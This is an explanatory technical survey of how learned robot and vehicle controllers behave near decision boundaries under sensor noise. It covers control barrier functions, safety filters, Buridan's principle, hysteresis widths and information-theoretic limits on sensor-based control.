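# Safe action by learned controllers when sensors are noisy and the right choice is unclear

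## Sensor noise, decision boundaries and safety margins

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions, such as how hard a car brakes, which way a drone banks or where a walking robot puts its next foot. It works from an estimate of the machine's situation, which software assembles from sources such as cameras, wheel encoders and satellite positioning. That estimate is always somewhat wrong, but the error usually does little harm. A car that is two centimetres to the left of where its software places it still drives well enough. The error causes trouble when a small change in the estimate changes the action altogether, because the sensor error then determines which action the controller takes, and the action may change a moment later as the error changes.

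The example throughout this section is a vehicle that drives straight at a round obstacle of radius 0.25 m, with its goal directly behind the obstacle, and has to pass on the left or the right. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares controllers in this set-up, with the obstacle at the origin, the goal 2 m beyond it and starting points around 2 m in front. The *state* is the vehicle's true position and velocity, where p is the position and y is its sideways part, positive to the left. The controller works from a *state estimate* instead of the true state. The *noise bound*, ε, is the largest estimation error the designer allows for, and the *uncertainty set* contains every possible true state consistent with the readings and that bound. If the estimate puts the vehicle 0.05 m left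 of centre and ε is 0.1 m, the true sideways position is between 0.05 m right of centre and 0.15 m left of it. The paper varies ε from zero to 0.5 m, the diameter of the obstacle.

### Two boundaries

Suppose the controller steers left whenever its estimated position is left of the centre line, and right otherwise. The centre line is then a *decision boundary*, the set of states where the chosen action changes. A controller can learn such a boundary without anyone programming it. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) trained a vehicle to get round an obstacle by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The reward treated left and right alike, and the learned policy split along the middle. The paper then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured sideways position. Vehicles that started 0.15 to either side still got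 past, because an error of 0.1 cannot move a reading of 0.15 across zero. The vehicle that started at zero crashed. Near the line, noise makes the policy steer left on one reading and right on the next, so the corrections cancel, and this vehicle's fixed forward speed kept it moving toward the obstacle. The paper's remedy is hysteresis, which makes the controller remember its current choice and change it only after the estimate has moved clearly past the boundary.

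Many learned controllers score every available action and take the one with the highest score. The *action margin* (usually called the "action gap" in the literature) is the best score minus the second best. It is zero on the decision boundary, and *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that small disturbances to the scores can change the policy only near such boundaries. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) shows that an error of size Λ in the scores can change the choice only where the margin is at most 2Λ. The factor of two arises because the best score can be too low by Λ while the second best is too high by Λ. If left scores 0.9 and right 0.6, errors smaller than 0.15 cannot change the choice. Applying this bound to a sensor also requires knowing how steeply the scores change with position, because the sensor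 error ε is in metres and Λ is in units of score.

The other boundary is the edge of the *safe set*, the states that count as safe. This set must exclude some states in which the vehicle is not yet touching the obstacle, because a collision may already be unavoidable. Suppose the vehicle can accelerate by at most 1 m/s² in each direction and is 0.2 m from the obstacle, closing head-on at 1 m/s. It needs 0.5 m to stop, and in the time left it can shift sideways by less than 3 cm, so no action will prevent a crash. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two sets. The constraint set contains the states that break no rule at this moment. A safe set lies inside it, and from each of its states some course of action keeps the system in the safe set from then on. The *safety margin* is the distance between the system's state and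 the edge of the safe set.

The edge of the safe set and the decision boundary can be far apart. If we ignore speed and assume a vehicle can stop or turn at will, everywhere outside the obstacle is safe. Two metres in front of the obstacle's centre and on the centre line, the vehicle has 1.75 m of clear space but is on the decision boundary. Level with the obstacle's centre and 0.30 m to the left, it has 0.05 m of clear space and is 0.30 m from the decision boundary. If ε is 0.1 m, the vehicle in the first position cannot tell from its estimate which side it is on, but it is not yet in danger. In the second position it is certainly on the left, but it may already be touching the obstacle. Keeping farther from the obstacle would fix the second problem but not the first. The first becomes dangerous if it lasts, because a vehicle that keeps advancing without committing to a side uses up its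 safety margin.

### Kinds of error

A noise bound describes *bounded error*, meaning that it sets a worst case without assigning probabilities to the errors within it. Holzinger and Althoff (2026), in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, tested programs that compute uncertainty sets from such bounds. Most of these programs alternate between predicting where every state in the current set could have moved and discarding the states that the next reading rules out. If ε is 0.1 m, for example, a reading of 0.05 m allows positions from −0.05 to 0.15 m, and a second reading of −0.08 m allows positions from −0.18 to 0.02 m. With no sideways motion between the readings, the true position must lie between −0.05 and 0.02 m. This set is much smaller than either reading allows alone, but it still includes positions on both sides of the centre line.

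*Random error* is described by a probability distribution. The standard tool for handling it is the Kalman filter, which combines a motion model with noisy readings to produce an estimate and a covariance, a measure of the estimate's likely spread. Gaussian (bell-shaped) error has no largest value, and a bound at three standard deviations leaves out about 0.3 per cent of errors, so a guarantee for random error has to be a probability. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) guarantee that the true state is outside the failure region with a chosen probability at each instant. They state explicitly that they do not establish the stronger claim that it stays outside for a whole run with the same probability. The difference can be large. If the risks at a hundred instants were independent, a 1 per cent chance of failure at each would give a 63 per cent chance of at least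 one failure.

Holzinger and Althoff hold that Kalman filters suffice for non-critical uses and that safety-critical ones require guaranteed bounds. The logic is right, but someone has to supply the bound. The guarantee is void if the bound is too small, and if it is too large the controller becomes *conservative*, meaning that it stays safe by being slower or stopping more often than the danger requires.

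Either sort of error can also be steady or fresh with each reading. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, calls an error systematic if it stays constant over repeated measurements or varies predictably. Random error varies unpredictably, and people generally assume that it averages to zero. A noise bound can cover both. In the running example, if the estimate is 0.1 m to the left of the truth for a whole run, a vehicle that is really 0.05 m right of centre always gets a reading of 0.05 m left, so it steers left without dithering. But the steady bias also reduces the safety margin. When the vehicle draws level with the obstacle at an estimated 0.30 m, it is really at 0.20 m, which is inside the obstacle. Fresh noise largely averages out over a long approach, but it flips the choice back and forth at the decision boundary.

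Rober and colleagues drew one bias per simulated run and held it fixed, so their results bear mainly on steady error. Their robot dog also had a steady error. It underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, which is 0.36 m after 2 m and more than the obstacle's radius. Robustness to steady error does not necessarily carry over to fast noise, or vice versa. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tested robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations. Under fast noise, simple feedforward networks trained with noise succeeded 17 to 30 percentage points more often on one task than networks trained on clean readings. Under a large steady offset, training with noise raised success by 0 to 20 points, on small samples, which the paper considers too little to count as protection.

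### The barrier condition and the safety filter

Control theorists write the motion of many machines as

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, x′ its rate of change and u the action. The drift f(x) is what the state does when the controller does nothing, as a rolling car keeps rolling, and g(x) gives the direction and strength with which each action pushes. A function h describes the safe set: h(x) is at least zero for safe states and negative for all others. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system which starts in such a set stays there exactly when h is never falling at the edge, provided that h has a nonzero slope there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the modern form, which applies inside the set as well:

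∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under action u, where the gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h grows fastest. On the right, α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. This inequality is the *barrier condition*. It allows h to fall, but the fastest it may fall decreases as the state nears the edge, and reaches zero at the edge. A function h is a *control barrier function* if there is always an available action that meets the condition.

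In the simplest version of the vehicle, the action is the velocity, so f is zero. Let h be the distance to the obstacle's edge, ‖p‖ − 0.25, and let α(h) be h per second. The condition then limits the closing speed to 1.75 m/s at 1.75 m from the edge and 5 cm/s at 5 cm. It does not restrict motion around the obstacle. If the action is acceleration instead, h must include speed, because otherwise u drops out of the inequality.

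A *safety filter* changes the controller's action only when that action would break a safety condition. The filter that Ames and colleagues describe solves a small optimisation problem at every instant to choose, from the actions that meet the barrier condition, the one closest to what the controller proposed. Other filters switch to a separate fallback policy at the edge of the safe set. Wang and colleagues note that switching restricts the controller least in principle, but can produce chatter if the controller keeps driving back to the edge. Both kinds of filter are attractive for learned controllers because the safety argument depends on the filter and requires no proof about the network.

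The filter keeps the vehicle out of the obstacle but does not ensure that it gets past. On the centre line, the nearest permitted action to "straight ahead" is "straight ahead, slower", so the vehicle creeps up to the obstacle and stays there. Stalling need not be limited to that exact line. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied a close relative of this filter that adds a soft requirement to make progress toward the goal. They proved that a stopping point on the obstacle's edge can draw in vehicles from all around that point. In their simulation with a round obstacle, a vehicle that started far away never reached the goal. The sensing was perfect, so a stalled vehicle is not by itself a sign of noise.

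When sensing is imperfect, a safety filter loses its guarantee if it treats the estimated state as the true one. Paudel and Borquez point out that by the time the filter intervenes, the true state may already be one from which no action can keep the system safe. They add that the estimation error changes as new readings arrive, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it a second later.

### Three remedies and the evidence for them

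One remedy keeps the single estimate and tightens the barrier condition by a margin, so that the action stays safe if the estimate is somewhat off. A second needs no probabilities and requires a *common safe action*, one that is safe for every state in the uncertainty set. A third trains a network on examples that include sensor error and uses it to set the amount of caution. Rober and colleagues, who propose a method of this third kind, report that filters with an added margin tend to allow collisions as the error grows, while filters that require a common safe action become too conservative when it is unclear which way to steer.

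There are five kinds of evidence. One is mathematical proof, which covers every state and error its assumptions allow, including the infinitely many that are never tested. If the real error exceeds ε, or the real vehicle does not move as modeled by f and g, the proof does not apply.

Computer verification checks one trained network over a whole region of inputs at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks of a single decision from checks of a whole run. In its example of a single-decision check, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier must show that no reading within the noise bound makes the policy choose "forward". The dithering vehicle would pass this check because it always chooses left or right, yet it still hits the obstacle. To detect that failure, a verifier has to follow the *reachable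 set*, all the states the system can reach from given starting states under given noise, which takes far more computation. Even the single-decision problem is NP-hard, so the worst-case time for an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods compute with sets that are larger than the true ones, so they may fail to certify a safe controller.

A statistical guarantee uses samples to bound the failure rate at a stated confidence level. For example, if a controller completes a thousand independent runs without a collision, we can be 95 per cent confident that its collision rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. This bound applies only to conditions like those sampled.

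Controlled experiments can show which of several controllers does best under the same noise. They can often show why, because the experimenter knows the true state as well as the estimate. Marzari and colleagues point out that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. Records of deployed vehicles involve real sensors, weather and road users, and the mileage can be enormous, but nobody sets the sensor error on a public road or logs the exact true state beside the estimate. These records therefore seldom show whether noise near a decision boundary caused a car to crash or stall.

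## Proofs that small sensor noise can defeat a sharp choice

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) proves, assuming only continuity, that a device that has to choose between two actions can run out of time even if its sensors are perfect. Sensor noise does more damage when a vehicle makes the same choice again at every step.

### Buridan's principle

The name comes from an old puzzle about an ass that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and Aₜ(x) is the position after t seconds of an ass that started at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. The argument assumes that Aₜ(x) is continuous in x, meaning that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in where the ass is at time t. Aₜ(x) therefore takes every value between 0 and 1, so some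 starting point leaves the ass exactly halfway at time t, and nearby starting points leave it close to halfway. So for every t, there is an interval of starting points from which the ass has reached neither bale. If t is longer than an ass can live without food, an ass that starts in that interval starves.

The interval may be extremely narrow, but it is never empty. Lamport's principle is that no device can always choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on an input that varies continuously. The proof doesn't depend on how the ass chooses, so it also applies to drivers and circuits if they behave continuously.

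Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must then decide whether to cross or wait. Suppose the train reaches the crossing at time zero and the car reaches the stop sign at time x. A car that arrives long before the train is on the far side at time zero, and one that arrives after the train is still on the near side. The car's position at time zero varies continuously with x, so some arrival time in between puts the car in the middle of the track as the train comes through. Because the track has width, this happens for a range of arrival times. In practice, the driver would start to cross, hesitate, and perhaps alternate between brake and accelerator, although either crossing promptly or waiting would have been safe. Lamport suspects that such accidents happen, but he gives no examples and calls the question open because investigators do not look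 for this cause.

### Objections and replies

A driver whose default action is to stop whenever the choice is unclear must still judge whether it is unclear, which is another discrete decision about a continuous quantity. Similarly, a learned controller that brakes whenever its action margin is below some threshold replaces the boundary between left and right with two new ones, between left and braking and between braking and right.

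Stopping can still prevent the crash if the driver does it gradually. In another of Lamport's examples, a car approaches a tree in the middle of the road. The driver can reduce speed by an amount that depends continuously on how close the car will come to the tree, so that a car heading straight for it stops in front. No starting position then leads to a collision. The car may sit in front of the tree for a long time, like Buridan's ass, but Lamport thinks this is much less likely than a crash would be if the driver had to choose at full speed. A safety filter can prevent a vehicle on the centre line from crashing in much the same way, but it can leave the vehicle stuck for good.

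Randomness does not remove the problem either. Lamport argues that tiny vibrations prevent anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but that a vibration is as likely to keep a randomly placed ball up as to knock it down. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017) treats noise as one more, unpredictable input. Some combinations of inputs still hang the device, and the noise only makes it impossible to know which.

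Lamport and Palais's proof needs continuity only over finite stretches of time. They point this out to answer an objection about the flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit. A flip-flop always settles at 0 or 1, so its final value jumps as the starting voltage varies, which looks like a breach of continuity. But the proof allows two nearly equal starting voltages to end at different values, as long as the circuit behaves almost identically for a long time first.

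To make this exact, they treat the device as a map from whole input histories to whole output histories, and count two histories as close if they stay close throughout a long finite window. Suppose the device signals one decision with a positive pulse and the other with a negative pulse. A positive pulse that comes later and later approaches an output with no pulse at all, and so does a negative one. The two decisions are therefore connected by a continuous path of ever later decisions, with "never" in the middle. A deadline cuts that path. The proof then has three parts:

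1. The map from inputs to outputs is continuous.
2. A continuous path joins any two inputs.
3. No continuous path joins the two decisions if every output along it has to meet the deadline.

A continuous map turns a path of inputs into a path of outputs, so the device misses the deadline for some input on the path.

### How far continuity holds, and why computers still work

The proof depends on its first part, continuity. If ordinary differential equations govern the device, continuity follows from known theorems under fairly natural conditions, even when the equations include delays. For partial differential equations, Lamport and Palais knew of no general result. Lamport also says he has no general argument for quantum devices, which might escape the proof because a measurement of an electron's spin gives either "up" or "down". He examined one such device and found that it fails, because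 confining the electron's position as it enters spreads out its possible speeds, so a few electrons travel fast enough to pass between the two detectors.

No experiment can settle the matter either, because a device that has not decided within a week might still always decide within a year. There is much better support for the more modest practical conclusion that a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. Lamport reports that a cleverly designed test circuit can make an arbiter, a component that decides which of two signals came first, hang for milliseconds when it normally needs a microsecond.

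Engineers live with this by waiting. In a well-designed circuit the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time. The University of Washington's *Calculating probability of failure* gives the average time between failures as

exp(t/τ) / (T₀ · f · a)

where t is the time allowed for settling, f the clock frequency, a the number of outside signal changes per second, and τ and T₀ constants of the circuit. With its typical values of 1.5 nanoseconds for τ and 0.4 seconds for T₀, a 10 MHz clock and a million signal changes per second, a wait of 50 nanoseconds gives a failure about every 75 seconds. A wait of 75 nanoseconds gives one about every 41 years. The constants differ a good deal between circuits, and Kinniment (2009) puts the wait for one failure per century at about 35 times τ.

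A learned controller on a computer faces this problem mainly when sensor signals are converted to digital numbers. After that, picking the higher of two scores takes a fixed time and always produces an answer, so Buridan's principle is a minor concern for a single decision. But a vehicle steering around an obstacle makes the decision many times, and a prompt answer at every step does not guarantee a consistent course.

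### How noise holds a vehicle on the boundary

A controller is memoryless if its action depends only on the current state estimate. With perfect sensing, a memoryless controller that steers left on one side of a line and right on the other appears to avoid Buridan's principle, because the principle assumes continuity and the controller's action jumps at the line. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues (2007) showed in *Hybrid MPC* how small a sensing error is enough to defeat such a controller.

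Suppose the vehicle moves less than a distance δ per step and is within δ of the decision boundary, on the side from which the controller would take it left. Some point z on the other side is less than δ away. A sensor error equal to the gap between the vehicle and z makes the controller steer right, as it would at z. If the vehicle crosses the boundary, it is still within δ of it, because the step was shorter than δ. If it does not cross, an imaginary vehicle that started at z and made the same move would still be on the right-going side and less than δ from the real one, so the boundary runs between them. In both cases the real vehicle ends the step within δ of the boundary, so the same argument applies to the next step.

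A sequence of errors no larger than one step can therefore keep the vehicle near the boundary until it hits the obstacle or, if it is able to stop, keep it in front of the obstacle indefinitely. At 1 m/s, errors of 10 cm are enough with ten decisions per second, and errors of 1 cm are enough with a hundred. Deciding more often thus makes the vehicle easier to trap, but this does not happen when it drives to a single point with nothing in the way. Tuna and colleagues show that a suitable controller then ends up near the point, at a distance at most proportional to the noise, however fast it samples.

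As the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the tolerance to sensor error disappears. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues (2006) proved in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that, for any ε above zero, errors smaller than ε can keep a vehicle near the boundary if it starts within ε of it.

These proofs cover the worst case, in which an adversary who knows the true state chooses the error at each step. Ordinary sensor noise is less harmful. Tuna and colleagues also ran simulations with random errors, spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8. Their vehicle moved forward at a fixed speed of 1 and sideways at the same speed, starting 1.5 units in front of a block that extended 0.5 to either side of the centre line. A memoryless controller crashed in 5,110 of 50,000 runs (10 per cent) when each step was 0.1 long, and in 6,125 (12 per cent)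 when each step was 0.001 long. Shortening the steps a hundredfold therefore raised the crash rate by only about a fifth, although the average number of direction changes per run rose from 2.6 to 263. These crashes occurred with errors that could exceed the block's half-width.

### Why an obstacle forces a boundary

Every memoryless controller that can get past an obstacle has such a boundary somewhere. Sanfelice and colleagues start by assuming that the controller brings the vehicle safely to the goal from every starting point. From each starting point in front of the obstacle, the vehicle then passes it on either the left or the right. Both groups of starting points exist, since from a point close beside the obstacle only one side is sensible. Together they fill the free space in front of the obstacle. That space is in one piece, so the groups must touch, and they touch along the boundary.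 More training or a larger network can move or bend this boundary but cannot remove it.

A controller whose action varies smoothly with the estimate never jumps from left to right, but it cannot steer a vehicle around an obstacle to the goal from every starting position. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021) describe this as a known topological obstruction in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*. If a ring of vehicles surrounds the obstacle and all use the same smooth controller, the ring moves and stretches as they drive but does not break. If every vehicle reached the goal, the ring would shrink to a point there. Like a rubber band around a post, the ring cannot shrink to a point beside the obstacle without passing through it, so at least one vehicle must fail to arrive.

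Extra directions of escape do not help a machine that cannot stop. Lamport considers an aeroplane that must pass to the left or right of a balloon, or over or under it. He draws a rectangle of starting positions large enough that a plane starting on any edge clears the balloon on that side. The points where these planes pass the balloon form a loop around it. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, the loop shrinks too and must sweep across the balloon, so some starting position inside the rectangle leads to a collision.

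Designers of smooth controllers usually settle for reaching the goal from "almost all" starting points. Sawant, Polushin and Tayebi (2024) explain in *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control* that this means all except a set with zero area or volume. A randomly placed vehicle would never start in that set, but Berkane and colleagues note that arbitrarily small adversarial disturbances can turn its points into places where the vehicle stays.

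All of this concerns controllers without memory. The proof does not cover recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, but training is not guaranteed to make them use that memory to stick to a side.

### Hysteresis and the width it needs

Hysteresis replaces the single switching line with two. In the running example, positions to the left of centre are positive. A vehicle committed to the left switches to the right only when its estimate falls below −w/2, and a vehicle committed to the right switches to the left only when its estimate rises above w/2. In the overlap between the lines, which has width w, the vehicle keeps its current choice.

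Noise alone cannot reverse the choice if the overlap's width w is larger than 2ε, where ε is the noise bound. When the vehicle switches from left to right, its estimate is below −w/2, so its true position is below −w/2 + ε. To switch back, its estimate must be above w/2, so its true position must be above w/2 − ε. The vehicle would therefore have to travel at least w − 2ε to the left while the controller steers it to the right.

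If ε = 0.1 m and w = 0.24 m, the switching lines are at −0.12 and 0.12 m. Suppose a vehicle's true position is −0.03 m, slightly right of centre, and it is committed to the left. A reading of −0.13 m makes it switch to the right. The highest possible reading from the same position is 0.07 m, which is below 0.12 m, so it keeps going right. If w were only 0.1 m, the lines would be at −0.05 and 0.05 m, and alternating readings of −0.06 and 0.06 m, both possible for a vehicle at the centre, would reverse the choice each time.

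For the same reason, a controller whose scores can each be wrong by up to Λ should drop its current action only when another scores better by more than 2Λ.

Tuna and colleagues tested a range of widths in the simulation described above. With errors of up to 0.8, the condition requires a width of 1.6. The table gives crashes per 50,000 runs.

| Width of overlap | Crashes, steps of 0.1 | Crashes, steps of 0.001 | Average switches, steps of 0.001 |
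|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,110 | 6,125 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 1,575 | 2,638 | 101 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 298 | 17.7 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Crashes had disappeared by a width of 1.5, slightly less than the guarantee requires, presumably because random errors seldom produce the worst sequence. The guarantee also requires the vehicle to begin choosing early enough, which for a width of 1.6 means more than 1.3 units in front of the block. In the worst case, a bad first reading sends a vehicle 0.8 units right of centre to the left. Another bad reading turns it round just before it reaches the centre line, and it must then move 0.5 units right to clear the block. Its sideways and forward speeds are equal, so it uses 1.3 units of road. Neither condition depends on the step length, so faster sampling no longer weakens the controller.

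A vehicle that remembers its choice will sometimes stick to a poor one. With ε = 0.1 m and w = 0.24 m, a vehicle 0.22 m to the right of centre may still be committed to passing on the left. To clear an obstacle of radius 0.25 m, it must then move 0.47 m to the left, although 0.03 m to the right would have been enough. A wide overlap also delays the response when the obstacle moves or a new one appears. Tuna and colleagues warn that too much overlap makes a system "obstinate rather than decisive", and they have no general rule for choosing the amount. They also describe a case where memory helps with a moving obstacle. The obstacle follows the vehicle sideways, one step behind, and a memoryless planner keeps changing course and never gets past. A planner that abandons its stored plan only when that plan's cost is more than 1.4 times that of the best new plan does get past.

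Buridan's principle still applies with hysteresis. Comparing an estimate with −0.12 m is a discrete decision about a continuous quantity, so the hardware that makes it can in theory hang. But switching slightly early or late no longer matters much, and the remaining risk of a hang is tiny and one that circuit designers already manage.

Later work extended the remedy beyond one round obstacle. Berkane and colleagues proved that a switching controller with hysteresis reaches the goal from every starting point among suitably separated ellipsoidal obstacles. Sawant and colleagues proved the same for convex obstacles of any shape that the robot discovers with a range scanner, and tested their controller on a small wheeled robot. Both proofs assume that the vehicle reaches any commanded velocity instantly, and they cover hand-designed controllers. A learned policy without memory is still subject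 to the impossibility results and lacks these guarantees, so Hysteresis-Based RL builds the memory into the learned controller.

### Limits set by the sensor

Hysteresis makes a vehicle keep to the side it has chosen, but if only one side is open, the vehicle must also choose correctly. The sensor limits how often any controller can do that. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derived a limit on average reward that no controller can exceed, whatever its size, training or computing power.

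For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the limit depends on two quantities. One is R₀, the best average reward that a robot could get with no sensor at all. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor reading and the true state, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state. In the version based on the standard measure of difference between probability distributions, the best achievable reward is at most the largest p for which

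p ln(p/R₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − R₀)) ≤ I

The left side is zero when p equals R₀ and grows as p rises above it, so the robot's information limits how far it can improve on blind action. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a sensor reports the correct side 80 per cent of the time. Guessing gives R₀ = 0.5, the information is 0.193 nats, and the formula gives a maximum p of 0.8. The robot achieves this by following the sensor, so no other rule can do better in this simple case.

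In their harder example, a robot faces six cylinders at random positions, takes one reading from a depth sensor, and commits to one of ten fixed paths. It scores 1 if it gets through and 0 if it collides. The sensor measures distance along a set of rays, with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and a 5 per cent chance that a ray misses an obstacle. With 5 rays, no controller can score more than 0.79 on average, so any controller would collide in at least 21 per cent of cases. This limit is calculated from random samples and holds with 95 per cent confidence. A small neural network with 50 rays scored about 0.86, which is better than any controller could do with 5.

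The result depends on an accurate model of the sensor and of where obstacles tend to be. It also allows the robot only one sensor reading, whereas a vehicle that approaches slowly can take many. Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to several steps, but their method goes through every sequence of actions, so the computation grows quickly with the number of steps. The more recent *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that a wrong action carries at least a fixed penalty. It derives a loss from sensor noise that remains even if the controller can represent its uncertainty perfectly.

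The multi-step limits can also be very loose. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, trace this to the earlier method's measure of information, which assumes an uncontrolled system. An uncontrolled vehicle wanders widely, so each reading narrows down its position a great deal. If its position and the sensor error both follow bell curves, with spreads of 1 m and 0.1 m, a reading carries about 3.3 bits. If good control keeps the position spread to 0.1 m, a reading from the same sensor carries half a bit.

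Their method uses this connection to find a lower limit on the average cost of any controller. A controller with a low average cost must keep the state close to its target, which caps the information that its sensor can supply. That cap in turn implies a minimum cost, and the lower limit is the cost at which the two requirements agree. In a simple linear problem with a known optimum, the limit was more than 80 per cent of the optimal cost when sensor noise was high. For a simulated car following a figure of eight with a fairly accurate position sensor, the limit was only about 10 per cent of the cost of a standard controller, which leaves open whether a much better controller exists.

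## Proofs for controllers that add a margin to their estimate

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and its only action is its speed. If h is the distance to the wall, the barrier condition limits the speed to α times that distance. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 1 m/s when the wall is 1 m away. But the robot has only an estimate of the distance. If the estimate can be wrong by up to ε, the true distance is at least the estimate minus ε, so the robot is safe if it obeys

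speed ≤ α × (estimate − ε)

With an estimate of 1.0 m and ε = 0.3 m, the limit falls from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s.

The robot comes to rest when it estimates that the wall is 0.3 m away. If that estimate is 0.3 m too high, the robot is at the wall, and if it is 0.3 m too low, the robot is still 0.6 m away. A margin can also rule out every action. Suppose the robot in a narrow corridor estimates that each side wall is 0.25 m away. No action satisfies the rules for both walls, because the rule for the left wall requires the robot to move right at 0.05 m/s or more and the rule for the right wall requires it to move left at 0.05 m/s or more.

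### Tightening the barrier condition

The wall is a simple case because the safe direction is the same everywhere. Near a round obstacle, an error in the estimate also changes what each action does to h. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a condition that covers both effects:

∇h(x̂)·f(x̂) + ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)u ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖)

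Here x̂ is the state estimate and ‖u‖ is the size of the action. L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the Lipschitz constants of ∇h·f, α(h) and ∇h·g, which are upper limits on how steeply each quantity changes with the state. The last term is the margin, which grows with the size of the action because a mistake about direction does more harm when the action is larger. If there is always an action that meets the condition with some slack, h is a *measurement-robust control barrier function*.

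With all its terms moved to one side, the ordinary barrier condition permits an action when c(x, u) ≥ 0. The value of c can change by at most ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) between the estimate and the true state. The tightened condition requires c to be at least this large at the estimate, so c is at least zero at the true state, and the ordinary theorem applies there. The guarantee therefore covers the original safe set. For the wall, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is α, which gives the rule above.

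The extra terms can slow the vehicle from the first section more than safety requires. The action is again the velocity, and the obstacle has a radius of 0.25 m. The direction away from the obstacle changes fastest at the obstacle's edge, where a sideways step of 1 cm turns it by 0.04 radians, so L₃ is 4 per metre. With ε = 0.1 m and 1.75 m of estimated clear space, the condition limits the head-on speed to about 1.18 m/s. Subtracting ε from the distance would allow 1.65 m/s, which is also safe here. The filter's limit is lower because it applies the steepest slope found anywhere to every position.

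If ε reaches 0.25 m, the radius of the obstacle, the margin grows with the action at least as fast as the action can help. Pushing harder then achieves nothing, and wherever the estimated clear space is less than ε, no action meets the condition. A function that is valid with perfect sensing is therefore not valid with this sensor. In general, Dean and colleagues show that a permitted action exists if ε is below the larger of these two numbers:

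- ‖∇h·g‖ / L₃, which is large where actions have a strong and predictable effect on h
- (∇h·f + α(h)) / (L₁ + L₂), which is large where the machine is safe even if it does nothing

The result assumes that actions can be as large as necessary, so a machine with a weak motor may have no permitted actions left at a smaller error.

This limit can also be used as a specification for a perception system. A designer who plans by true positions has to halve it, because the estimate can be off by ε. The vehicle then tolerates errors below 0.125 m close to the obstacle and below 0.5 m where it has 1 m of clear space, so training images should be densest where the tolerance is smallest. In the paper's error model, quadrupling the number of nearby training samples halves the part of the error that comes from noisy training labels. That model comes from a method that averages nearby examples, and the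 paper does not prove it for neural networks.

Two assumptions limit where the theorem applies. It assumes that the error is a fixed function of the state, which fits a miscalibrated camera better than noise that changes with each measurement. It also assumes that the controller's action varies continuously with the estimate. Dean and colleagues could not prove this for the exact filter. They proved it for a relaxed filter, which does not strictly guarantee safety because it can violate the safety condition for a large penalty.

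They tested the relaxed idea's parent condition on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its tilt and tilt rate within limits.

The filter applied the tightened condition to both limits. With a constant tilt error of 0.2, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the tightened one. The result was the same when the tilt came from a virtual camera and a model trained on 800 labelled images. In that run the largest error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The Lipschitz constants were also estimated from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can be lower than the true constant but never higher, so the margin may have been too small. Tests on a physical Segway came later.

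### Designing without knowing the size of the error

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use a margin that does not contain ε:

∇h·f + ∇h·g u ≥ −α(h) + γ₁‖∇h·g‖ + γ₂‖∇h·g‖²

The designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂, and the filter evaluates the condition at the estimate. A function h is a *robust control barrier function* if there is always an action that meets the condition. If actions can be as large as necessary, every ordinary control barrier function is also robust, because the added terms are zero wherever the action does not affect h.

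The proof treats an error in the estimate as an error in the action. Suppose the controller's action differs by at most D from the one it would take with perfect sensing. This difference can lower the rate of change of h by at most D‖∇h·g‖. If D is no larger than γ₁, the γ₁ term offsets this reduction and the original set stays safe. If D is larger, the remaining shortfall is at most (D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). The guarantee then applies to a larger set, in which h can be negative as long as α(h) ≥ −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂).

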